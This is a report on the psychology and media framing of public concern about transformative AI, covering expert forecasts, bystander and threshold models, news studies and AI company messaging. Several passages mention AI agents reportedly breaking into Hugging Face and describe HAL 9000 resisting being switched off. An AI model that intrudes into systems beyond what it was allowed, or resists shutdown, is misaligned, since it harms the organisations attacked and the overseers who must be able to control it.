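Experts also disagree a great deal with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The vast majority of forecasts predicted much slower progress than the heads of AI companies, who were saying superintelligence was imminent. Someone who hears a chief executive promise superintelligence within a few years and a professor say 2050 has some reason to wait before raising the alarm.

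Expert forecasts are weak support for confident doubt, however, because they can depend heavily on how the questions are asked. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* discussed a survey of 352 researchers who had presented at two machine-learning conferences. Those asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people gave even odds of it happening within 121 years. Others, asked about every task instead of every occupation, gave even odds within 44 years. Readers of the essay pointed out that the people asked about occupations had first estimated dates for several particular jobs, which may have made their final answer later.

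Yudkowsky also recalled that Wilbur Wright, two years before he helped achieve powered flight, thought it was fifty years away. Such cases show that experts can be wrong about timing, but not that AGI is near, since people have also said "fifty years" about things that did take fifty years.

Doubt explains why unconcerned people say nothing, but it explains much less about the silence of people who tell pollsters they expect extinction. It also fits badly with Americans' views on whether AI is overhyped. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the podcast host Wiblin in September 2025 that 21 per cent of US adults thought people were making a bigger deal of AI than it really is, while 36 per cent thought they were making a smaller deal of it. But that question was about AI in general.

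People can also worry about AI without expecting it to be transformative. The public expects smaller changes than experts do, but is less optimistic about them. In the institute's spring survey, 42 per cent of the public expected AI's overall effect on the United States over twenty years to be positive, compared with 57.5 per cent of experts.

### Death, doubling and personal relevance

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that three features of human psychology work against warnings about extinction: people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay little attention to things unconnected to their own lives. They take all three from research on other subjects.

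The argument about death relies on terror management theory. On this theory, awareness of our own death causes anxiety, and we protect ourselves by clinging more tightly to our existing beliefs and self-esteem. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death while others write about something neutral, such as watching television. After a distracting task, everyone rates an essay that praises or criticises their country. If the theory is right, those who wrote about death should like the patriotic essay more than the others do. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will catch people's attention and then lead them to dismiss it.

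Hundreds of experiments since the 1980s have reported such effects, often large ones, but recent attempts to replicate them have gone poorly. In *Many Labs 4* (2019), 21 laboratories with 2,220 participants tried to reproduce a classic 1994 result and failed under every condition tested. Trippenbach and colleagues do not cite the 1994 experiment, but it belongs to the same line of research as the older studies they cite. *A set of failed replications of the mortality salience effects* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) also did not find that people defended their worldviews as expected.

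Twenty-two laboratories in 11 countries, with 3,447 participants, confirmed the narrower claim that researchers can bring death to the front of people's minds (Rife, 2025, *Registered Replication Report*). The other replications failed to find the next step, in which people respond by defending their beliefs, and the argument about AI needs that step.

None of these experiments measured whether people talk about a danger, either. People readily discuss murders, plane crashes and epidemics. Trippenbach and colleagues cite *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, as a success in mobilising the public, which they attribute to viewers being able to connect it with Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War. That explanation may well be right, and it supports their point about personal relevance. But the film's success counts against their point about death, because few subjects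 remind an audience of death more forcefully than nuclear war.

Exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, is better supported. Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that length doubles every six months. After ten doublings, or five years, it would reach 1,024 hours, about half a year of full-time work. Someone who saw it go from one hour to two and expected another hour every six months would predict 11 hours.

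Psychologists have documented the bias since the 1970s. A 2021 study cited by Trippenbach and colleagues found it even in highly educated people who knew about it. In experiments early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans underestimated how quickly infections would multiply, and correcting the mistake increased their support for social distancing.

The Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey allows a rough check of whether exponential growth bias explains the public's forecasts of AI progress. It used a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems: the length of software task, in the time a human expert would need, that AI completes with 80 per cent success. The figure was an hour and a half when the survey opened. The median member of the public expected it to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours in 2037. That is slower than even linear growth. If the figure rose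 from 1.5 to 3 hours in about eight months and then kept adding the same amount, it would reach 8 hours in 2029, or around the end of 2027 if it kept doubling. Exponential growth bias therefore cannot be the whole explanation. People may expect progress to stall, or may have answered two unfamiliar questions without comparing their answers.

The median expert expects 8 hours in 2030, which is also later than a straight line through the experts' own forecast for 2026 would suggest. Experts presumably know what exponential growth looks like, and some may have good reasons to expect a slowdown.

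On personal relevance, Trippenbach and colleagues cite the self-reference effect. In the classic experiments, people remembered words better when they had considered whether the words described them. Psychologists have found this many times, but it is a finding about memory. It gives us some reason to think that a nurse will remember a story about AI in hospitals better than one about swarms of nanomachines, but it doesn't show whether she will talk about either.

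The paper's more direct evidence is online search data. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letter and the one-sentence statement of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides after conversations with chatbots. Parents could easily imagine such a death in their own family. The stories were also new, shocking and widely covered, so personal relevance may not fully explain the rise in searches.

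In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues also tested six kinds of messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, who found those about extinction the least motivating. The study did not establish why. Respondents could have felt threatened by the extinction messages, not believed them or seen no connection with their own lives.

### Waiting for others to speak

People may also keep quiet because of what they think others think. Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, a German pollster and political scientist, called one version of this the spiral of silence in the 1970s. In her account, people fear isolation and constantly try to sense which opinions are gaining or losing support. Those who believe they are in the minority say less, which makes their opinion seem rarer than it is, so others who share it fall silent too. To measure people's willingness to speak, she asked respondents whether they would join in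 if a stranger on a long train journey raised a controversial topic.

The effect seems to be real but small. A 2018 meta-analysis of 66 studies, with more than 27,000 participants, found a correlation of about 0.1 between believing that others agree and being willing to speak. This means that the belief accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in willingness to speak. The effect was stronger for conversations with family, friends and neighbours, which matter most here.

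Most Americans are worried about AI, so a spiral of silence should keep them quiet only if they think they are in the minority. Psychologists call this mistake pluralistic ignorance, in which most people in a group privately hold an opinion but wrongly believe that most of the others don't.

Studies of attitudes to climate change have found that people underestimate how many others share their views. In a study of more than 6,000 Americans published in 2022, between 66 and 80 per cent supported various major climate policies, but people guessed that only about 37 to 43 per cent of other Americans did. In earlier experiments, American students who were worried about climate change were less willing to discuss it if they thought their classmates weren't worried, partly because they expected to seem less competent.

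Neither study was about AI, and the comparison is imperfect. Climate change had been a partisan issue in the United States for decades by then, while AI had divided the parties much less. But warning about AI carries its own risk of embarrassment, because anyone who talks about machines taking over can expect a joke about *The Terminator*. Yam wrote that a notable share of Pew's respondents mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey* in their own words. These films give people something to compare the danger with, but may also make them reluctant to talk about it with others.

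### The smoke and the alarm

Yudkowsky's essay contains the best-known argument that embarrassment keeps people from acting on the risk from AGI. It begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke. When students were with two actors who pretended not to care, only 10 per cent did. When three real participants sat together, nobody reacted in five of the eight groups, even after the smoke made them cough.

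If the students in these groups had behaved as they did alone, at least one of the three would have reported the smoke in about 98 per cent of groups, but this happened in only three of the eight. In Yudkowsky's explanation, each student tried to look calm while checking the others, saw that they looked calm too, and took this as a sign that nothing was wrong.

A fire alarm, he argues, is useful mainly because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without looking foolish. It is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. Students in a smoky room may think they are hesitating because they are unsure about the fire, when they are really afraid of what the others will think.

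Yudkowsky claims that AGI will never set off such an alarm, because every sign of it will be open to argument. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people could conclude that chess was easier than they had thought, and they can say the same about each later achievement. Leading researchers had written that they would believe AGI was close once they could see how to build it with their current tools, but Yudkowsky thinks it would then be too late to prepare. He concludes that concern will not become respectable in time, so people should act without waiting for that.

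Later research mostly supports the bystander effect. Barleben and O'Mahony's *Bystander Effect* describes a 1981 meta-analysis of 56 comparisons, in 48 of which people helped more often when alone than in groups. About 75 per cent helped when alone and fewer than 53 per cent in groups. But the effect depends on who the others are. In one experiment, women who watched footage of a man attacking a woman said they were more likely to intervene when among other women, and less likely when among men. A worried teacher might therefore find it easier to talk about AI in a staff room full of teachers than at a party.

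All of these experiments involved emergencies that lasted minutes. Talk about AI goes on for years, and people can raise the subject with one friend before they raise it with more people.

Grace (2021), a researcher on the future of AI, accepts that embarrassment makes people too cautious about showing fear but rejects the idea that an alarm frees them to show it. Real alarms often fail to do this. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store, ten people died in the restaurant, reportedly after some diners were reluctant to leave their meals or go without paying.

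Grace thinks societies usually recognise dangers more gradually. Evidence accumulates, discussion grows, and a few people speak early despite the embarrassment, which makes it easier for others to follow. On this view, society does respond to AI, but more slowly than it should. Her examples are videos, social media posts and one disaster whose causes she is unsure about, so they show that people can ignore alarms but not how often they do.

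### One early speaker

In 1978 the American sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model that shows how much can depend on those early speakers. Each person in the model has a threshold, the number of others who must already be doing something before he or she joins in. In an office of 100 people who are all worried about AI, the thresholds for talking about it might run from 0 to 99, with one person at each.

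Ana has a threshold of 0, so she brings up AI at lunch whatever the others do. Ben has a threshold of 1, so he joins in once Ana has spoken. Carla, whose threshold is 2, joins in after Ben, which is enough for the next colleague, and so on until all 100 are talking.

Now suppose Ben had taken a job elsewhere the month before. Ana still brings up AI, but Carla needs to hear two people talk about it before she will, and Ana is the only one she hears. Everyone else needs even more, so Ana remains the only one of 99 who talks about it. A pollster would find the same level of worry in both offices, since everyone in both is worried.

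The same reasoning works for any other threshold. If the person with a threshold of 20 leaves, the talk spreads to the 20 people with lower thresholds and stops there, because the next person needs 21 people to be talking already.

| Office | People who end up talking |
|---|---:|
| One person at each threshold from 0 to 99 | 100 of 100 |
| The person with threshold 0 leaves | 0 of 99 |
| The person with threshold 1 leaves | 1 of 99 |
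| The person with threshold 20 leaves | 20 of 99 |
| The person with threshold 1 leaves, then news lowers everyone's threshold by one | 99 of 99 |
| Two people at each threshold from 0 to 49, and any one of them leaves | 99 of 99 |

The case with the news is relevant to 2026. After Ben has left, the news lowers Carla's threshold from 2 to 1, the next person's from 3 to 2, and so on, which closes the gap he left. An event that makes each person slightly bolder can therefore raise the number of speakers from one to 99, even though nobody has become more worried.

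The model is not always so fragile. In the table's last row, two people have each threshold, so no single departure stops the spread. In real offices, unlike in the model, people hear only some of their colleagues, forget what they heard and get bored of a subject. Granovetter's model shows that widespread silence is compatible with widespread worry, but researchers would have to measure people's thresholds for talking about AI to find out whether this is what happens.

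### Other troubles and nothing to be done

A person may also be too worried about other things to worry about AI. The psychologist Elke Weber and others have proposed that we have a "finite pool of worry", so more concern about one thing leaves less for the rest. She pointed to Argentine farmers, who became less worried about the climate as they became more worried about political instability, although the climate risk had not changed. Americans' concern about climate change also fell during the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

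The idea held up poorly during Covid-19, which was a harder test. British researchers surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020 and found that the pandemic had not reduced their concern about climate change. In 2023, Weber herself and her colleagues published studies from several countries in which people who worried more about Covid-19 did not worry less about the climate. Their attention did seem limited, though, since they posted less about the climate while the pandemic was in the news.

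This distinction between worry and attention would explain how someone can worry about AI but rarely mention it. A rent increase need not make her worry less about AI, but talking about it may take up her limited time with friends. The evidence for this distinction also comes from climate change. Surveys that ask people to choose their top issues cannot show whether the distinction holds for AI, because a respondent who adds AI to a full list has to drop another issue, even if she is still just as worried about that issue.

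Helplessness may also keep worried people quiet. Trippenbach and colleagues report that their respondents in five countries saw AI as something that happens to them. Participants in their focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Wiblin said in his interview with Yam that people who disliked smartphones could refuse to buy one, but workers can't refuse when their employer replaces them with AI.

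Health researchers have long found that frightened people are more likely to act if they believe it will help. But this evidence is about action, and people often talk about things they can't change, such as the weather. Helplessness is more likely to keep people quiet when a conversation is supposed to end in a plan. A father who worries that AI may make his daughter's degree worthless may not bring it up if he has no advice to offer.

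### The growth of attention in 2026

AI rose sharply among Americans' political priorities during 2026. This is some evidence about which explanations for worried people's silence are right, although people's priorities are only an indirect measure of how much they talk about AI.

The early part of the rise does not seem to have come from a growing belief in transformative AI. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the impact the public expected by 2040 hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25 on Silver's scale, although AI was already climbing voters' lists of priorities by then. The institute's public panel consists largely of people who had already taken part in research, so it may not follow general opinion exactly. Belief may also have grown after the summer's incidents, but no comparable survey covers that period.

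AI rose on the list of priorities in September, when employees of a leading AI company warned that it could kill everyone, and rose again in October. If people avoided the topic because it made them think about death, it should have fallen. Opposition to data centres was already growing before the warnings, which weakens the argument that people turned to data centres and jobs to avoid thinking about extinction.

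Personal relevance and helplessness explain the rise better. A data centre affects the people who live near it, and they can attend a planning meeting or vote against a councillor. They have no similar local way to influence the development of superintelligence. If this is the main reason for the rise, then the rise is weak evidence that people have become more willing to talk about transformative AI.

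Competition from other troubles, above all the cost of living, probably held AI back without stopping it.

The social explanations fit the autumn best. The people who spoke out in September worked in the industry, so listeners could hardly dismiss them as ignorant of the technology. Their warnings may have lowered the threshold for everyone else, as in the office without Ben. The rise was also fairly steady, at about 5 percentage points a month, which looks more like Grace's gradual escalation than a sudden alarm. Yudkowsky can reply that the signs were still open to argument, since President Trump called the warnings a hoax.

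Heavy news coverage could have produced the same rise without any change in what people find embarrassing. To tell the two explanations apart, a pollster could ask the same people every month whether they had talked about AI and how many of their friends they thought were worried about it. If news coverage alone is responsible, people will talk more even when they still think their friends aren't worried.

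## How news media and fiction frame advanced AI

Heavy news coverage may have helped make AI a higher priority for Americans in 2026. But most AI news has been about products, companies and present uses rather than transformative AI, and only a small share has mentioned human extinction. Reporting became more critical after ChatGPT appeared, though journalists still rely heavily on company sources. The best-known picture of an AI catastrophe comes from *The Terminator* and similar films, which came out decades before today's chatbots. Nearly all the research covers AI in general and written news, and the most recent figures end in June 2026, just before the attack on Hugging Face.

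### What people think about, and how

Agenda-setting is the media's influence on what people think about, while framing influences how they think about it. If a newspaper prints ten stories in a month about its town's lead pipes and none about the buses, residents may come to see the pipes as a more important problem, whatever angle the stories take.

In the classic study of agenda-setting, during the 1968 US presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and compared the answers with the amount of news on each issue. The two rankings matched almost perfectly. An experiment can separate agenda-setting from framing. Researchers test agenda-setting by changing the number of stories people see about a subject, and framing by keeping the number the same and changing what the stories stress.

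Studies of news coverage count how often each topic appears and compare how outlets describe it. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied 12,385 online articles about harms from AI, published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the harms into seven categories. Right-wing and left-wing US outlets both often covered the misuse of AI, for example for disinformation or cyberattacks. It appeared in 43 per cent of articles from right-wing outlets and 36 per cent of those from left-wing ones. But right-wing outlets warned that the government would make AI "woke", while left-wing ones warned that AI would help far-right conspiracy theorists. The researchers counted topics but only gave examples of the wording, so their evidence is stronger on what outlets cover than on how they frame it.

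### Who supplies the news

In 2018, Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* analysed eight months of AI reporting in six British news outlets. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, from running shoes to sex robots, and 12 per cent mentioned Elon Musk, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Journalists presented AI as a solution to problems as different as cancer and coffee delivery, and rarely asked whether it was the best one.

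Later studies also found that company voices were prominent, though each measured this differently. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) looked at everyone New York Times reporters mentioned or quoted between January and March 2024. Civil society organisations made up 3.5 per cent of those mentioned. Reporters called company staff "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert".

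The most recent figures come from *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), an analysis of 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026 for CARMA, a firm that monitors the media for public relations departments. The figures need some caution because chief executives make up "almost half" of all commentator voices in the summary but 30 per cent in the chart, where other senior executives make up another 25 per cent.

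| News examined | What the researchers measured | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Six UK outlets, study from 2018 | Individual sources who came from industry | 33% | Reuters Institute |
| Three US newspapers, July 2021–June 2022 | Articles that cited somebody from a company | 75% | Vicsek and colleagues |
| New York Times, January–March 2024 | People quoted who worked in commercial technology | 67% | Barakat |
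| 500 outlets in 45 markets, January–June 2026 | Leading commentators who were company executives | 55% | Sanchis |

These percentages cannot show whether companies have gained or lost influence, because an article that cites one executive and five critics still counts towards the 75 per cent.

The tone of an article tends to match the interests of the people it cites. For *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) had three graduate students hand-code 208 articles about AI from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. Of the 52 articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71 per cent mainly stressed benefits, compared with 12 per cent of the 41 that cited nobody with such a stake.

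This doesn't prove that the sources changed the reporters' minds. A reporter covering a product launch will naturally call the manufacturer, and one investigating a biased hiring tool will call its critics. Reporters can also disagree with everyone they quote. Of the articles that cited only people with a stake, 21 per cent still focused mainly on drawbacks, because the journalists added their own criticism.

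### Products, harms and extinction

Of the 208 articles on AI that Vicsek and colleagues studied from elite American newspapers in the year before ChatGPT, 90 per cent focused on the present. The most common complaint, found in 53 per cent of the articles, was that AI didn't work well enough. Five articles mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and usually in criticism of hype. But according to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Fast and Horvitz had earlier found growing concern about losing control of AI in thirty years of New York Times coverage.

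News coverage of AI grew sharply and took on a darker tone after ChatGPT's release. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared 5,846 articles from the six months before and after the release, and found that language about danger and risk took up a larger share afterwards. They don't claim that ChatGPT caused the shift. They also point out that coverage grew so much that almost any AI-related subject would have received more space, even if its share had shrunk.

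The best estimate of how much AI news concerns existential risk comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which draws on 42,853 online articles on AI from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Of these, 16,312 reported some harm. Half of those mentioned harms to society, such as job losses or political manipulation, and a third mentioned legal and rights-related harms, such as privacy violations or discrimination. Extinction, loss of control and similar dangers appeared in 7.2 per cent of the articles that reported harm, or just under 3 per cent of all the AI articles.

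Both percentages are rough, because GPT-4o put about one in seven of the harms into a plainly wrong category in a test, and the researchers could not collect most paywalled articles. Still, the true share for existential risk would have to be almost twice the estimate to match discrimination, which appeared in 13 per cent of the articles on harms, and more than three times the estimate to match economic harms such as job losses, which appeared in 25 per cent. Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-wing ones, in 9.1 per cent of their articles on harms compared with 6.8 per cent.

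More recent coverage has remained favourable on balance, but less so. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026), a hand-coded study of 498 articles on AI in Danish companies, found that 47 per cent were positive. Sanchis found that the share of positive articles worldwide fell from 57 per cent in 2025 to 47 per cent in the first half of 2026, while the negative share rose from 13 to 28 per cent. Loss of human oversight was the leading risk in the coverage in 2025, but cybercrime and misinformation overtook it in 2026. A few weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which gave reporters a story that involved both cybercrime and loss of control.

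### Why a forecast is hard to report

News is mostly about things that have happened. A reporter can check whether a company has released a model or dismissed 500 people, but has no documents or witnesses with which to check a prediction about 2040. The attack on Hugging Face was easier to report because it had a date, a victim and, by late August, technical reports.

Reporters usually deal with technical claims by asking experts, but experts disagree about transformative AI. Jascha Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, according to Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026). Whether AI could escape human control at all remains highly contested, and journalists can't settle the question on deadline.

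The people who best understand the most advanced systems mostly work for the companies that build them. University researchers are not always independent either, since many of those quoted in American newspapers were describing systems they were developing. Former employees know the companies from the inside and tend to be more critical, but some have fallen out with their employers. Campaigners want regulation and need donations. Newsrooms have also cut science and technology reporting, as Brennen said when the Reuters Institute published the British study, so they have fewer specialists to judge these claims.

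### Do "both sides" stories mislead?

In *The media reckons with AGI*, a prediction for 2025, Hashim accused journalists of repeating a mistake they had made with climate change. He argued that they had spent decades presenting climate science as evenly split between scientists and sceptics, and were now dismissing AGI as a marketing stunt. Hashim has a professional interest in more AI journalism, since he edits a publication on AI and was grants director at Tarbell, which funds such journalism.

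The charge that news media gave false balance to climate change is well supported. In 2004 Maxwell and Jules Boykoff reported that 53 per cent of a sample of American newspaper articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were warming the planet and the view that natural causes were. Scientists had largely agreed by then that humans were responsible. There is no such agreement about transformative AI, so an article that quotes both sides may be accurate.

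An article that gives equal space to a researcher who fears catastrophe and one who considers it a fantasy can mislead readers, who may conclude that the chances are about even. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is fast, so on probability alone the article would overstate the risk. But such a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity, and a 2 per cent chance of that amounts to an expected toll of about 16 million deaths. Given that toll, the subject seems to get too little coverage, since it appears in fewer than 3 per cent of AI articles.

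The tone of the news does not suggest that American journalists single AI out for alarm. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used two language models to assess 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language news organisations, published between January 2022 and September 2024. It also assessed 4,000 articles that came up in the same search but were about something else. In North America, 33 per cent of the AI articles were negative, compared with 41 per cent of the others. In China, India and the Middle East, 13 to 15 per cent of the AI articles were negative.

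North American articles were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson than those elsewhere. The gap shrank to 5 points once the researchers controlled for negative tone. That adjustment probably removes too much, because an article can be negative because it warns about AI. The comparison with other North American news doesn't have this problem, and it shows that AI gets gentler treatment than most subjects.

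Journalists may instead overstate how certain AI is to transform society. João Magalhães and Rik Smit examined reporting from June 2020 to September 2023 in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found that journalists treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its outcome as uncertain, and often compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães thinks this served technology companies because it left little room for people who wanted to stop or resist AI.

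None of these studies counted how often articles set a believer in transformative AI against a sceptic, so Hashim's comparison remains untested. Before 2023, the main problem was that elite American newspapers hardly mentioned transformative AI.

### The issue-attention cycle

In 1972 the American economist Anthony Downs argued that public attention to many problems follows a cycle. At first only specialists worry. Then some dramatic event alarms the public, which confidently expects a solution. Next, people realise what the solution would cost and who would have to give something up. They become discouraged or bored, and attention declines. Afterwards the problem gets little attention, though somewhat more than before the cycle began.

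The first half fits AI fairly well. Specialists discussed the danger for years before ChatGPT and the 2023 open letter alarmed a wider public. Since then, the arguments have largely been about the drawbacks of acting on it, such as slower growth or falling behind China. But even in 2023, few people searched online for "AI extinction", so the public may have discovered AI without paying much attention to the most drastic warnings.

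The second half of Downs's cycle fits AI badly. In the three American newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues studied, coverage of AI rose from 2016, peaked in 2019 and then fell, which looks like the decline Downs described. But coverage surged in 2023. If that surge had begun an ordinary cycle, attention to AI should have been fading by 2026. Instead, the share of Americans who named it among their top five issues tripled between December 2025 and October 2026. Coverage could have dipped in between. The newspaper count ends in 2024, and the CARMA figures begin in 2025 with different outlets, so there is no continuous record from 2022 to 2026.

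Downs's reasoning helps explain the failure. He expected attention to fade when a problem hurts only a minority, arises from arrangements that benefit the majority or a powerful few, and no longer produces exciting events. AI benefits a powerful few, but most Americans expect it to cost jobs, and new models and incidents keep giving journalists something to report. Downs also expected concern about pollution to last longer than most, because pollution was visible and threatened almost everyone. Data centres are visible too, but an AI system slowly escaping human control might not be.

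### HAL and the Terminator

In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 kills most of a spaceship's crew after two of them plan to disconnect it. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network starts a nuclear war and sends a killer robot back in time. Pew's respondents brought up these two films, and Pew's Eileen Yam told Wiblin that she could not remember any feature film about a sinister smartphone. She thinks such stories may have prepared people to fear AI, whereas nothing had prepared them to fear earlier digital technology. In 1999, 62 per cent of those Pew asked liked having access to so much information through the internet. Yam also pointed out that people knew when they were using the internet but often can't tell when they are dealing with AI.

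Films make the danger of advanced AI easier to imagine than forecasts do, but some also make it easier to dismiss. HAL is fairly close to what many researchers fear, software that resists being switched off because that would interfere with its mission. The Terminator is an armed robot that travels through time, so a sceptic can point out that nobody is building anything like it, even though AI agents without bodies have attacked Hugging Face.

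Many academics dislike these stories. Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022). The scholars complained that journalists, companies and science-fiction writers swung between stories of miracle cures and machine takeovers. They wanted more stories about everyday life because they thought the dramatic ones distracted the public. The interviews did not test how audiences respond, and an experiment described in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025) has since challenged the claim about distraction. When Pew's respondents named the main risks of AI in their own words, they mostly described people losing abilities such as creativity, or losing control, rather than scenarios from films.

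The closest evidence on how disaster films affect their audiences is about climate change. British researchers questioned cinema-goers before and after they saw *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), in which global warming sets off a new ice age within days. Afterwards, viewers were more worried about climate change but thought extreme events less likely to result from it. Nobody appears to have tested whether a film about AI has the same effect, but if it did, pollsters would find more concern about AI and fewer people expecting a catastrophe.

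### Podcasts and online video

Many Americans no longer get their news mainly from newspapers. In the *Digital News Report 2025*, an annual international survey of news audiences, 54 per cent of Americans said they had got news from social media or video platforms in the past week, compared with 50 per cent for television. Twenty-two per cent had come across news or commentary from the podcaster Joe Rogan in the week after President Trump's inauguration. Rogan has interviewed Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as well as Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly wipe out humanity. But the survey covered news in general and did not measure how many people heard those interviews.

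View counts are a poor measure of how many people watch a video. Since March 2025, YouTube has counted a view of a short video as soon as it starts to play, and one person who watches a clip ten times can add ten views. Sanchis reports that AI became a more common subject in the world's hundred most popular podcasts, where executives presented their optimistic views at length, but she counted episodes rather than listeners. A three-hour conversation gives a guest time to explain a forecast step by step, but many hosts don't check guests' claims the way an editor would.

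### Does coverage change minds?

News coverage of AI often matches public opinion. In the 15-country poll by Public First, the United States and Canada had the most pessimistic publics, and Piper and Pearman found the most cautionary AI news in North America. But people in India or China may be more hopeful about AI because they have seen living standards rise quickly, regardless of news coverage. Research cited in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) links following AI news to both trust and fear, so the direction of any effect is unclear. Coverage and opinion can also move in opposite directions. In the first half of 2026, Sanchis found fewer signs of trust in media coverage of AI, while the share of the public who trusted AI rose from 26 to 30 per cent.

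A close match between news coverage and public concern would not show which came first. Editors print more about subjects that readers already care about. An event can also affect both, as when a programmer hears about the attack on Hugging Face from a colleague before any newspaper reports it. The Chapel Hill study had the same weakness, because the voters and the journalists may both have been responding to the campaign.

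The strongest evidence that coverage gets people talking comes from an experiment published in 2017. Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish stories on agreed policy subjects, such as immigration or climate, in randomly chosen weeks. In those weeks, Americans wrote more social media posts about the subject, and the extra posts over the week came to about 63 per cent of a normal day's total. Because the weeks were random, the stories must have caused the increase. None of the stories was about AI, and the experiment measured social media posts rather than conversations in person. But it makes it plausible that more coverage of transformative AI would get some people to speak up, including people who were already worried.

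## What AI companies and their political groups tell the public

Company executives made up more than half of the leading commentators in AI news in the first half of 2026, but AI companies also reach the public directly. They buy advertisements, their leaders publish long essays, and since 2025 executives and investors have paid for political groups that try to influence elections. In 2026 several companies warned more urgently that AI was dangerous, and some of their leaders called for a slower pace of AI development. The political groups spent tens of millions of dollars on campaigns whose advertisements hardly mentioned AI. Most Americans worry that the companies are not doing enough to prevent serious harm, but only about a quarter regard the companies' warnings as marketing.

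### Assistant, abundance, race and danger

Advertisements mostly present AI as a helpful everyday product. In spring 2026, a promotional email suggested using ChatGPT to "draft a kind text asking to reschedule" a meeting. Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* quotes the email as an example of how small the advertised benefits are. It also criticizes many AI commercials at that year's Super Bowl, with lines such as "You can just build things", as too vague to remember. Someone who knew AI only from such advertising would have no reason to expect it to transform society.

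The companies' leaders promise much more in their essays, where they describe transformative AI as good news. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that AI might compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s.

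When companies address the government, they often talk about a race with China. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, showed that America's lead was narrow and shrinking. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published its position on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to the software developer Willison (2026), Amodei warned in it that authoritarian governments might overtake the United States and build stronger models. Amodei also wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one.

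Finally, companies describe AI as a danger that needs rules. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree while an army cuts down his forest. Companies have released such warnings with their products for years. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 had a section on how people might misuse the model to make bombs or mix dangerous chemicals.

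A company can believe all of this at once. But although talk of a race and talk of danger are both alarming, the first is a reason to speed up AI development and the second is a reason to slow it down.

Amodei has tried to combine warnings about AI with talk of its opportunities. In a 38-page essay from January 2026, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he criticised the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 for exaggerated language that reminded him of religion or science fiction. He also criticised the later focus on AI's opportunities, because he thought the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023".

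### The calls to slow down in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, because it considered the model too powerful to release widely. Altman called this "fear-based marketing", but OpenAI soon released its own security tool, also with restricted access, as Fast Company noted.

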